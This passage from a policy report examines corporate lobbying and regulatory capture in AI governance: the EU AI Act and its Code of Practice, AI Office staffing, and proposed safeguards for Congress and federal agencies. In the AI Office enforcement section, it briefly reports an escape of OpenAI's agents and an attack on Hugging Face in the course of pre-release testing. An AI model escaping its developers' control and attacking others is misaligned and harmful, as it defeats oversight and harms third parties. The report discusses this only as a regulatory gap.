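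The British institute also relies on voluntary access and staff from the labs, yet it is effective, so these alone do not make a testing body ineffective. Its larger budget probably explains part of the difference, since it can employ more than three times as many people as the American centre. Politics may matter as much, because most frontier AI firms are American, and a British report that embarrasses one of them does less damage to an industry that the British government wants to promote. Leung's second job also shows that a testing body can work closely with a head of government without being silenced, provided that the government wants to hear the results and lets the public see some of them.

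## The EU AI Act before lawmakers and before the AI Office

The European Union has a regulator with powers that the American and British testing bodies lack. Since August 2026, its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to test companies' models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Many of those companies had already lobbied over the duties it enforces, first with the lawmakers who were writing the EU's AI Act between 2021 and 2024, and then with the experts and officials who were writing a Code of Practice on how to comply with it.

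### What OpenAI asked for

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had to agree on a text. The proposal put its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and barely covered models that people could use for almost anything. In 2022 lawmakers considered treating these general-purpose systems as high-risk too.

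*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that OpenAI sought to narrow the Act's high-risk category, citing Commission records obtained through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI staff told Commission officials that they worried about the high-risk label. In September, the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper asking them to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. The paper also requested exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions, or drafting exam questions that a person would check.

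Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 without that amendment or a rule treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave "foundation models", the large models behind products like ChatGPT, a shorter list of duties that included risk assessments. OpenAI said it supported the separate category. A policy adviser at European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI had got what it asked for.

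The documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted but weaker evidence that the company caused the result. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, and OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its views. Lawmakers also had a legitimate reason to agree, because a model's risk depends partly on its use. The same model can write poems and rank job applicants, and only the ranking is likely to keep someone from getting a job.

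### Three governments and their AI companies

By the autumn of 2023, Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the Council, favoured stricter duties for the most capable models. These would have included adversarial testing before release, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and outside audits afterwards. Then France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described a Council meeting that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

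The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). Agence Europe reported that companies would also publish technical data sheets on their models. Taylor Wessing attributes the change to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which feared that strict rules would leave them further behind American and Chinese rivals. Cédric O, who had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised Mistral.

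American companies also lobbied. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that these companies had privileged access to senior policymakers in the last stage of the talks.

Parliament and the Council reached a deal that December. The table compares the main requests with the Act they adopted in 2024.

| Request | What the Act says |
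|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default (OpenAI) | The label depends mainly on how people are meant to use a system |
| Exempt tools that only help a person decide (OpenAI) | Many such tools are exempt |
| Use codes of conduct instead of binding duties (the three governments) | The duties are binding, and following a voluntary code is one way to show compliance |
| No penalties at first (the three governments) | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, but only from August 2026, a year after the duties began |

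The three governments therefore lost on their main demand. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

The Act is narrower than Parliament's position, which would have required all providers of foundation models to assess risks. It lets companies do the testing themselves rather than requiring outside evaluators. It also doesn't specify how much systemic risk is acceptable, which lawmakers left to the Code.

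### Who took part in the Code

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, to draft the Code. They included Yoshua Bengio, whom the US Senate had also called as a witness. About 1,000 people could send comments and attend meetings.

Model providers got more access than other participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that the chairs held separate workshops with providers. Fifteen of the companies listed for these workshops, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations couldn't attend. In the general meetings, they could submit questions through an online tool and vote on which ones they wanted answered, but they couldn't speak freely or use a chat. Sources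 told the investigators that the organisers had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but never did.

Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. A participant from Article 19, a human rights organisation, said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson said that "No one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with workshops that only one group could attend. A better defence is that the chairs needed to know what companies could do, and that the Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

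Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. In a June 2025 opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving privileged access to a few leading American companies.

The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes their complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. One consultancy, Wavestone, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the Code. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which earns a lot from selling AI services.

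Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and sometimes summarised written comments for the people drafting the Code. Someone who summarises 400 comments can influence a text by leaving out an argument or making one sound weaker, but the complaint doesn't identify a summary that did this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaign groups consulted, said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

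### From the second draft to the final Code

The clearest concession concerned which risks companies had to assess. The second draft, from December 2024, counted large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft each asked, in identical wording, to make assessing it optional, according to lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The third draft, from March 2025, made it optional and also softened several copyright duties to "reasonable efforts".

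ANSA (2025) reported that some members of Parliament protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that lawmakers had agreed on. If they were right, the change would be a departure from the statute, and Carpenter suggested measuring capture by such departures. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate against job applicants. The chairs therefore had a legal argument for the change that didn't depend on Google or Microsoft.

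The Code may also depart from the Act on energy records. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a member of Parliament complained that the Code excused companies from keeping some of the records that the Act requires (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*).

Companies got less of what they wanted on catastrophic risk. The third draft and the final Code, published in July 2025, both kept four risks on the mandatory list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies following the final version also had to consider threats to fundamental rights when they looked for other systemic risks, but discrimination stayed off the mandatory list.

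Both versions let each company write its own acceptance criteria, the tests for whether a risk is low enough. The company must define tiers of risk, explain why it would accept one tier and not another, and hold back a model that fails its criteria. Neither version sets a numerical limit, so each company decides how much risk to accept, as under California's SB 53. But the AI Office can question the criteria, and since August 2026 it has been able to use its legal powers if it finds the criteria inadequate.

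The final Code also kept a requirement for outside evaluation. Independent evaluators must examine a model with systemic risk unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. These exceptions could be broad, since there are few qualified evaluators and the company makes the first judgement about which models are comparable. The Code still requires more than the Act, which allows a company to rely on its own tests. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

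### The power to refuse to sign

The Code is voluntary. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories would have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that proved their compliance in other ways. Companies could still bargain by threatening not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said it wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign.

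This threat could have led even completely independent chairs to weaken the text. Suppose that ten companies pose equal risks. A strict code would halve each signatory's risk, but only four companies would sign it, so the total risk would fall by 20 percent. A looser code would cut each signatory's risk by 30 percent, and nine would sign, so the total would fall by 27 percent. Chairs who cared only about safety should therefore choose the looser code. An outsider who saw the text weaken after companies complained might call this capture. But companies have an incentive to exaggerate their unwillingness to sign, and the chairs couldn't easily tell which ones were bluffing.

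By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security but rejected those on copyright and transparency, which suggests that it didn't find the rules on catastrophic risk the most objectionable part. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. It must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

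### Seventy-one people

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, but most of them don't supervise frontier models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people work in the two units that enforce the rules, one for compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit for advanced models had 36 people in July 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said over 40 in a parliamentary answer (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

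The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units in 2027, bringing their total to around 110. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had said they needed 200. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

Pay and nationality rules both make it hard for the AI Office to hire. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, which is good pay in most of Europe but far below what frontier AI firms offer. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute can hire people from almost anywhere for many technical jobs, and in August 2025 it had about 250 staff, roughly 90 of them technical. At least two people had left the AI Office for the institute that year. Applications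 to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the office had still not filled the post by the autumn of 2025. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, now holds it.

A scientific panel of sixty outside experts can make up for some of the missing expertise. They may warn the AI Office about systemic risks and advise it on how to test models. Springlex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025) gives the panel's main conflict-of-interest rule. During their term, members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare their interests, and the AI Act requires the declarations to be public.

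These rules target present ties. A member who hopes to join OpenAI after leaving the panel has the same incentives as the patent examiners who were generous to their future employers. However, the public declarations make past ties easier to spot.

### The first four months of enforcement

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as "very cooperative". On August 24, the Office sent companies its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks.

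The escape of OpenAI's agents that July had already exposed a gap in the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the attack on Hugging Face was hard to deal with under the Act because the law generally exempts testing that a company does before releasing a model. A larger AI Office couldn't close that gap because it is in the statute. Voss also blamed the Commission, saying enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

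*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of Parliament urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they asked for more capacity to check those claims. This reliance on companies' own declarations is expertise dependence, but four months of cautious enforcement by a small, new office is weak evidence of capture.

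### Which stage gave companies more

On catastrophic risk, companies seem to have gained more from lawmakers than from the Code's drafters. Lawmakers dropped the idea of treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, limited the duty to assess systemic risks to the most capable models, and did not require external audits. The Code's best-documented concessions to companies were on discrimination and copyright. It went further than the Act on outside evaluation and told companies to hold back models that failed the companies' own criteria.

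This modestly supports the view that legislatures are easier to influence, but the conclusion depends on where the comparison starts. The Commission's 2021 proposal had almost no duties for general-purpose models, so by that measure lawmakers made the rules much stricter. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had drawn public attention to the subject, which under Culpepper's theory would have reduced companies' control over the outcome. The Code had no comparable starting point. Its chairs met the companies while drafting it, so they may have made some concessions before publishing anything.

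The chairs also had less power than lawmakers. Lawmakers could decide that a company had no duty to assess its model's risks, whereas the chairs could only explain how companies should carry out duties that already existed. Even if industry had completely captured the chairs, they couldn't have repealed the Act. They were outside experts with reputations to protect, not ordinary agency officials, and the AI Office and the member governments had to approve their work. The Code is therefore an imperfect test of the survey finding that business groups have less competition when they lobby EU agencies.

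Politics had also changed between the two stages. By early 2025 the Commission had promised to cut regulation, and President Trump had threatened tariffs against countries that fined American technology companies. In April the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. If the drafts became weaker because officials feared a trade war, the companies benefited, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require evidence that the companies had brought about the threats.

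The same difficulty applies to France and Germany in 2023. Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied their governments, but both governments also wanted a European company that could compete with OpenAI, much as American officials in the 1950s wanted nuclear reactors before most utilities did. A minister who believed that strict rules would put Mistral out of business needed little persuading. The Council is half of the EU's legislature, but its members are national governments, so a company that persuades a president or chancellor can change the legislature's position without winning over any members of Parliament. In February 2024, a few weeks before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment.

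## Proposed protections for legislatures

Companies seem to get meetings, drafting help and small amendments from legislators more easily than they get votes. The best-known proposals for protecting legislatures deal with election money instead, and in the United States the Constitution blocks many of them. Congress could hire its own experts or publish companies' requests with fewer legal obstacles.

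### A technical office for Congress

Legislators with their own technical advisers depend less on companies to explain AI to them. Wei and colleagues recommended building up this expertise in government. Congress had such advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from 1974 to 1995. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, report that at its peak the OTA had about 140 staff and cost $22 million a year. Committee chairs could request studies, outside experts reviewed them, and a board of legislators from both parties supervised the office. The OTA explained the options without recommending one. Senator Chuck Grassley credited it with saving $368 million on a single computer purchase.

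Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) despite its good work. Republicans won the House in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. A witness from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told a committee that the OTA did "good work and useful work" but that Congress should abolish it to gain the moral authority for larger cuts elsewhere. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues that the office's neutrality had made it credible to both parties but also easy to cut.

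*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, used data on 755,540 congressional witnesses to study what happened after the Office of Technology Assessment closed. The committees that had relied most on information from within Congress invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses after the closure. Perhaps legislators need some experts of their own to know which outside experts to call. Congress also cut House committee staff by a third between 1994 and 1996, so the closure may not explain the whole drop.

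The OTA's partial successor is a team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The team has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100 and has published a report on generative AI. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing" in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The team is also vulnerable to political fights over GAO's budget. Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) describes a Republican proposal to cut that budget by nearly half, which Democrats called retribution for the agency's finding that President Trump had illegally withheld funds. Congress didn't make that cut, but GAO planned its 2027 budget around 10 percent fewer staff than it had at the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

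Several proposals would rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) or strengthen its successor, a team at the GAO. Representative Mark Takano's bill would revive the OTA and speed up its reports (Congressman Takano's office's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*). The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would give the GAO team a permanent basis in law. Graves and Schuman would keep that team and add a smaller, quicker office beside it. Graves told Transformer that an equivalent of the old OTA would now cost about $100 million a year, ten times what Congress gives the government's AI testing centre.

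Speed may be a bigger problem than money. The OTA's studies took 18 months on average, so a study that began when the House passed its moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 would have come out in November 2026, after the main House proposal had changed completely. Germany's parliament, which kept its technology office, had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release. Even a fast office would have to rely on companies' own accounts of their unpublished tests unless Congress gave it access to the records.

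### Committee staff who stay

A technical office can explain how a model works, but committee staff negotiate the wording of a bill. The average congressional aide stays barely three years, according to New America's *Overworked and Underpaid*. One longtime aide admits in Truthout's *To Disempower Lobbyists, Give Congressional Staff a Raise* that it can be tempting to copy and paste what lobbyists send.

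Spending more on staff for every office probably wouldn't do much. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) found no evidence that representatives with larger staffs or higher staff spending were more effective lawmakers, though experienced aides did help committee chairs and new members. But the study measured success at lawmaking, and a chair could rate as effective by passing bills that lobbyists wrote.

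The results support paying a small number of committee aides much more. Giving 50 aides who work on AI an $80,000 raise each would cost $4 million a year, less than a sixth of what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Politics is a bigger obstacle than the expense, because voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff. Experience also makes aides more valuable to lobbying firms, so better pay would work best with limits on what aides can do after they leave.

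### Election money after Citizens United

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that corporations have a constitutional right to spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates. An appeals court then let independent groups accept unlimited donations, which led to super PACs. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also struck down limits on what parties can spend in coordination with their candidates. The limits on direct gifts to candidates remain in force (Covington, *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, 2026).

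To address AI money in elections, Campaign Legal Center calls for more disclosure of who pays for election spending, stricter rules to keep that spending independent of candidates and parties, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending.

Disclosure is the easiest of these protections to defend in court, since the Supreme Court upheld it 8 to 1 in *Citizens United*. The DISCLOSE Act would require groups that spend money on federal campaigns to name their major donors. *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Whitehouse's office, puts spending from hidden donors at more than $1.9 billion in 2024, up from less than $5 million in 2006. The Brennan Center notes that similar bills have passed the House several times, but none has become law. Under disclosure rules, donors lose some privacy and might face harassment.

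A donor disclosure law would tell voters little new about Leading the Future, whose largest donors are already public. It might tell them more about nonprofits linked to the AI networks, including those that favour regulation. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises these nonprofits for hiding their donors. But if the law covered only campaigns, it could miss Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that this group would advertise for federal AI rules in place of state ones, and an advertisement about a bill may not count as campaign spending.

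Stricter rules could also require super PACs to be more independent of the campaigns they support. A watchdog group was concerned that a super PAC supporting Alex Bores might be too close to his campaign. Such rules would make it harder for a candidate to direct how a donor's millions are spent, but they would not stop the donor from spending them.

Ending unlimited spending would require a constitutional amendment or a different Supreme Court majority, as the Campaign Legal Center's director, Adav Noti, accepts in *Get Big Money Out of Politics, or Risk Having Another Elon Musk*. An amendment normally needs approval from two thirds of each house of Congress and then from 38 states. Oklahoma recently became the 24th state to ask Congress for one, according to American Promise's *Campaign Finance Roundup* (2026). An amendment would also risk letting sitting legislators write limits that mainly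 hurt their challengers.

Montana's voters tried to avoid the ruling's effect in November 2026. Their Initiative 194 won 65 percent of the vote, and some nonprofits and the state Republican Party sued to overturn it the same day (Winger (2026), in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). Relying on the fact that companies get their legal powers from the state, the initiative withholds the power to spend on elections from companies, nonprofits and trade associations. Violators lose the right to do business in Montana, but individuals and political committees are exempt (ballot text in Bolton (2026), in *Dark money ballot initiative receives Montanans’ support*). If every state had this law, Greg Brockman could probably keep giving his own money to Leading the Future, while Anthropic would have to stop funding Public First. The law would therefore do more damage to the side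 that wants stricter AI rules.

In *The Politics of AI* (2026), former White House counsel Bob Bauer makes a narrower proposal: strengthening the ban on political spending by federal contractors, in place since 1940, to cover AI companies that sell to the government. He thinks the Supreme Court would probably uphold this. The present ban is easy to avoid. Transformer reports that Perplexity, an AI company with government contracts, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a separate entity. Executives' personal gifts would remain a problem unless Congress covered those too. Bauer cites an estimate that ten AI executives who attended a White House meeting had given a combined $145 million.

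Public financing would give candidates another source of money without limiting private spending. CREW's *Limiting secret money in politics* supports a federal programme to match small donations. If the government added six dollars to every dollar, a $50 gift would be worth $350 to the candidate. Bores would have needed about 23,000 such gifts to match the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against him, and taxpayers would have paid about $6.9 million of that for one candidate in one primary. The government couldn't pay candidates more whenever a super PAC spent money against them, because in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona scheme that tried to even out spending in this way.

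Congress could also lower the $5,000 limit on what a PAC may give a candidate per election. McKay's research on health lobbying suggests that direct contributions help groups get amendments, so a lower limit might affect the wording of bills. Companies could respond by giving more to super PACs. Legislators have less control over that money and may fear it more than direct contributions.

### Publishing what companies ask for

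American lobbyists have to report which issues and bills they work on, but not which clause they want to change. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) used these records to count 1,448 lobbyists working on AI for software and services companies in 2025, but the records don't show who wanted the word "imminent" in a bill. A better register would list the clause and the change requested. Committees could also publish any wording that outsiders send them, as agencies already do with comments on proposed rules.

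Publication wouldn't stop companies from supplying information, but rivals and safety groups could respond to it before the vote. McKay's health-bill study, which relied on written comments, shows that publication helps people detect influence, but not that legislators would accept fewer suggestions if those suggestions were public.

Lobbyists might make more of their requests by phone, so aides would have to record those as well. Logging 300 suggestions on a bill at ten minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time. Small groups would also have more paperwork, and an employee of an AI company might be afraid to warn a senator about a badly drafted clause. An exemption for individuals who aren't paid to lobby would help with that.

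### Travel, later jobs and shares

Limits on paid travel are meant to reduce the industry's access to aides and the social ties behind cultural capture. House rules already restrict trips funded by organisations that employ lobbyists, but they didn't prevent the industry-funded trip to Austin. Congress could ban industry-funded trips and pay for useful ones itself. At $2,500 each, sending the dozen aides to Austin would have cost $30,000. A ban on all privately funded trips, without public money to replace them, would leave aides knowing less about the industry and could stop trips organised by universities and safety groups.

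Cooling-off periods require former House members to wait one year before lobbying former colleagues, and former senators to wait two. Senior aides must wait a year, but only if they earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary. Some aides seem to keep their pay just below this threshold, especially on committees and in the Senate, where their connections are most valuable to lobbying firms. Congress could prevent this by applying the rule to everyone who works on a committee's bills, whatever their salary.

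A longer wait before former aides can lobby Congress should help, because much of their value to clients depends on contacts who still work there, and many of those contacts will have left within two or three years. But the rule would discourage some good candidates from taking an aide's job, which most people leave quickly, and former aides could still advise lobbyists without contacting Congress themselves.

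A ban on stock trading by legislators addresses a financial interest that exists even if no company tries to influence them. The House passed one in July 2026, by 232 votes to 198. The bill would bar members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying publicly traded stocks, and require them to give seven days' notice before selling any (Congressman Steil's office, *House Passes Steil's Congressional Stock Trading Ban*, 2026). Democrats objected that members could keep the shares they already had, and that the bill exempted the president and included an unrelated voter ID requirement. Semafor's *Congressional stock trading ban could fizzle in Senate* reported that the Senate wasn't expected to act soon.

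Under this bill, a legislator with $500,000 in Nvidia shares would still have a reason to oppose limits on AI chips. Making members sell their shares would remove that reason, though it might discourage some business owners from running for office. None of the disputes over AI bills described earlier is known to have depended on a legislator's investments.

### Committees and expiry dates

Splitting jurisdiction among committees keeps any one of them from controlling a whole field the way the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. The effect depends on whether a bill needs approval from every committee or only one.

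In the earlier example, a bill with a 70 percent chance at each of four stages had about a 24 percent chance of passing. If two committees in each chamber must approve it, the chance falls to 12 percent, and a company that wants no law has more places to block the bill. If either committee can send the bill to the floor, the chance rises to about 41 percent, assuming the committees decide independently. The second arrangement makes it harder for one chair to kill a bill, but it lets a company take its own bill to the friendlier committee.

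Congressional committees already share jurisdiction over AI. The House Science Committee approved the bill on the government's testing centre, for instance, while an Energy and Commerce subcommittee oversees AI more generally. A monopoly like the Joint Committee's is therefore unlikely at present, and gridlock is the greater risk.

Scheduled reviews would let legislators correct an outdated definition, such as one based on a test that new models can pass without being safe, but they would also give companies another chance to weaken the law. If a safety law expires unless Congress renews it, and renewal has the same 24 percent chance as the bill above, opponents will usually win by blocking a single stage. If the law instead stays in force during the review, opponents have to win a new vote to change it.

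An expiry date works better on a concession to industry than on a rule that restricts it. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have limited state AI laws for three years, after which companies would have needed Congress to act again to keep the limits. Legislators still need good information when they decide whether to renew a concession, and Congress lacked it when it renewed the nuclear liability cap in 1965.

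### Effects on the AI bills

Publishing companies' drafting suggestions would probably have made the most difference to California's SB 53. Supporters of third-party audits would have known whom to answer before legislators removed the audits from the bill. Publication would have made less difference to SB 1047, because Anthropic had put its main requests in a public letter.

Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the House budget bill without noticing its moratorium on state AI laws. She needed a warning more than a long technical study, and a small office could have warned her by listing every AI clause in pending bills.

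In New York, technical advisers could have helped legislators answer Governor Hochul's complaint that the RAISE Act was vague. But disclosure rules would have revealed what companies asked Hochul for only if they covered the governor as well as legislators.

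## Proposed protections for agencies

Congress traditionally protected American agencies from political pressure by limiting the president's power to fire their heads. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission, and probably for most other commissions. Some legal scholars had already doubted that the protection did much to limit industry influence, and the ruling still allows most of the alternatives they proposed.

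### Barkow's list

Lawyers usually called an agency independent if it had three features: several commissioners ran it, the president could fire them only for a good reason, and it didn't have to send its rules to the White House for a cost-benefit review. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argued that these aren't enough when a rich industry presses an agency from one side and hardly anyone presses from the other. Gillian Metzger's review for Jotwell lists the other protections that Barkow emphasised:

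- guaranteed funding
- heads with relevant expertise, and limits on the jobs that officials can take afterwards
- relationships with other agencies and with the states
- the ability to gather and publish information, testify to Congress and represent itself in court

Barkow compared two consumer agencies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had the traditional protections but was notoriously ineffective, according to another Jotwell review. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, had several of the protections on Barkow's list, such as funding from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress's yearly budget. The bureau later won about $20 billion for consumers. But in 2025 President Trump's acting director tried to dismiss most of its staff, and Congress cut the maximum it could draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half. Barkow's protections may have helped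 the bureau resist pressure from banks, but they didn't protect it from a president and a Congress that wanted it to do less.

In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley (2010) replied that Congress will rarely reform a captured agency, because few voters would notice and the industry would fight to keep its advantages. If he is right, Barkow's list is most useful to legislators creating a new agency, such as one for AI.

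Bagley also wanted a government body to investigate claims of capture. His example was the federal pipeline safety agency, whose record came into question after a deadly gas explosion in California in 2010. Existing watchdogs rarely investigate whether capture or something else, such as a lack of money, explains a record like this. The Government Accountability Office answers to Congress, so it may be reluctant to examine pressure from legislators, and inspectors general mostly look for fraud and waste. Bagley would have put the new body in the executive branch, where he described inspectors general as fiercely independent. That placement looks riskier now, because Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

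### After Trump v. Slaughter

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission for any reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled a 1935 decision that had supported the design of dozens of other commissions. The majority held that an agency uses executive power, which belongs to the president, when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues in the government's name. An AI regulator would almost certainly do at least one of these.

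On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve keep its protection because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency couldn't claim. The Court also left open whether the president can directly fire lower-ranking officials whom an agency's head appoints. If the president can, that could include a head of model testing whose findings embarrassed the White House.

Congress can still make it harder for a president to control a commission by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree. If the president's party holds three of five seats and every decision needs four votes, at least one member of the other party has to agree. This would make it harder to either weaken or tighten a safety standard.

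The effect of a quorum requirement depends on what happens when the commission can't act. Suppose the Senate leaves too many seats empty for the commission to meet. If companies need its permission to release a model, releases stop. If they can release any model the commission hasn't blocked, they face no check. In that case, a company that dislikes the commission has a reason to lobby senators to keep the seats empty.

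The ruling may also allow an independent testing body with no power over companies. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". An AI testing office that reported to Congress might fit this description. It could tell legislators that a model was dangerous, but only an official whom the president could fire could block the model's release.

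AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* suggests making up for weaker independence with clearer statutes, more disclosure, and rules that officials can't change for a fixed period. Fixing a testing standard this way would protect it from a lenient president, but an AI test can become outdated within months, so the period would have to be short. *Slaughter* is about the federal constitution's grant of power to the president, so states can still protect the heads of their own agencies if their constitutions allow it.

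### Pay, later jobs and recusal

Congress lets the main bank and securities regulators pay more than the ordinary federal scale, and could do the same for AI evaluators. Paying 100 evaluators an extra $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, twice what Congress gives the government's testing centre. Higher pay would attract more applicants and make later industry jobs less tempting. If a company pays $600,000 a year, raising agency pay from $200,000 to $400,000 would halve what an evaluator gains by leaving, from $400,000 a year to $200,000.

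US law also lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which often keep paying them. This brings in experts quickly and cheaply, but it could recreate the problem if an AI company funds the university.

A cooling-off period, during which former officials can't work for companies they oversaw, removes the temptation more directly. It can also drive experts away. Suppose that 20 people are willing to test models for the government, but a quarter of them would hide a dangerous finding in the hope of an industry job. Each of the other 15 has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular danger. The chance that at least one of them finds and reports it is

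1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 79 percent

Suppose a two-year ban on taking industry jobs after leaving government makes all 20 testers willing to report problems, but half of them decide not to work for the government. With ten testers, the chance that at least one finds and reports a problem falls to about 65 percent. The ban improves testing only if more than 15 of the 20 stay. If paying testers a salary during the ban kept 18 of them, the chance would rise to about 85 percent.

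Another drawback of a ban on hiring from industry is that it leaves experts working for the firms. When a good engineer leaves a frontier AI firm for an agency, the agency gains an expert and the firm loses one. Ball suggests milder options for the private bodies he would like to certify developers, such as making staff sell their shares in AI companies or limiting the proportion of staff who come from industry.

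Selling shares matters even when staff recuse themselves from work on a former employer, because recusal doesn't cover the employer's rivals. A former Anthropic employee who doesn't evaluate Anthropic's models but keeps Anthropic shares could still profit from a harsh report on OpenAI.

These rules also need to cover outside contractors. Rachel Augustine Potter, who studied contractors that help agencies write rules, told Federal News Network that they may not face the same restrictions as federal employees who learn the same information. The study found that contractors had the opportunity to tilt a rule towards industry, but found no concrete evidence that they had done so.

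### Access to models and test results

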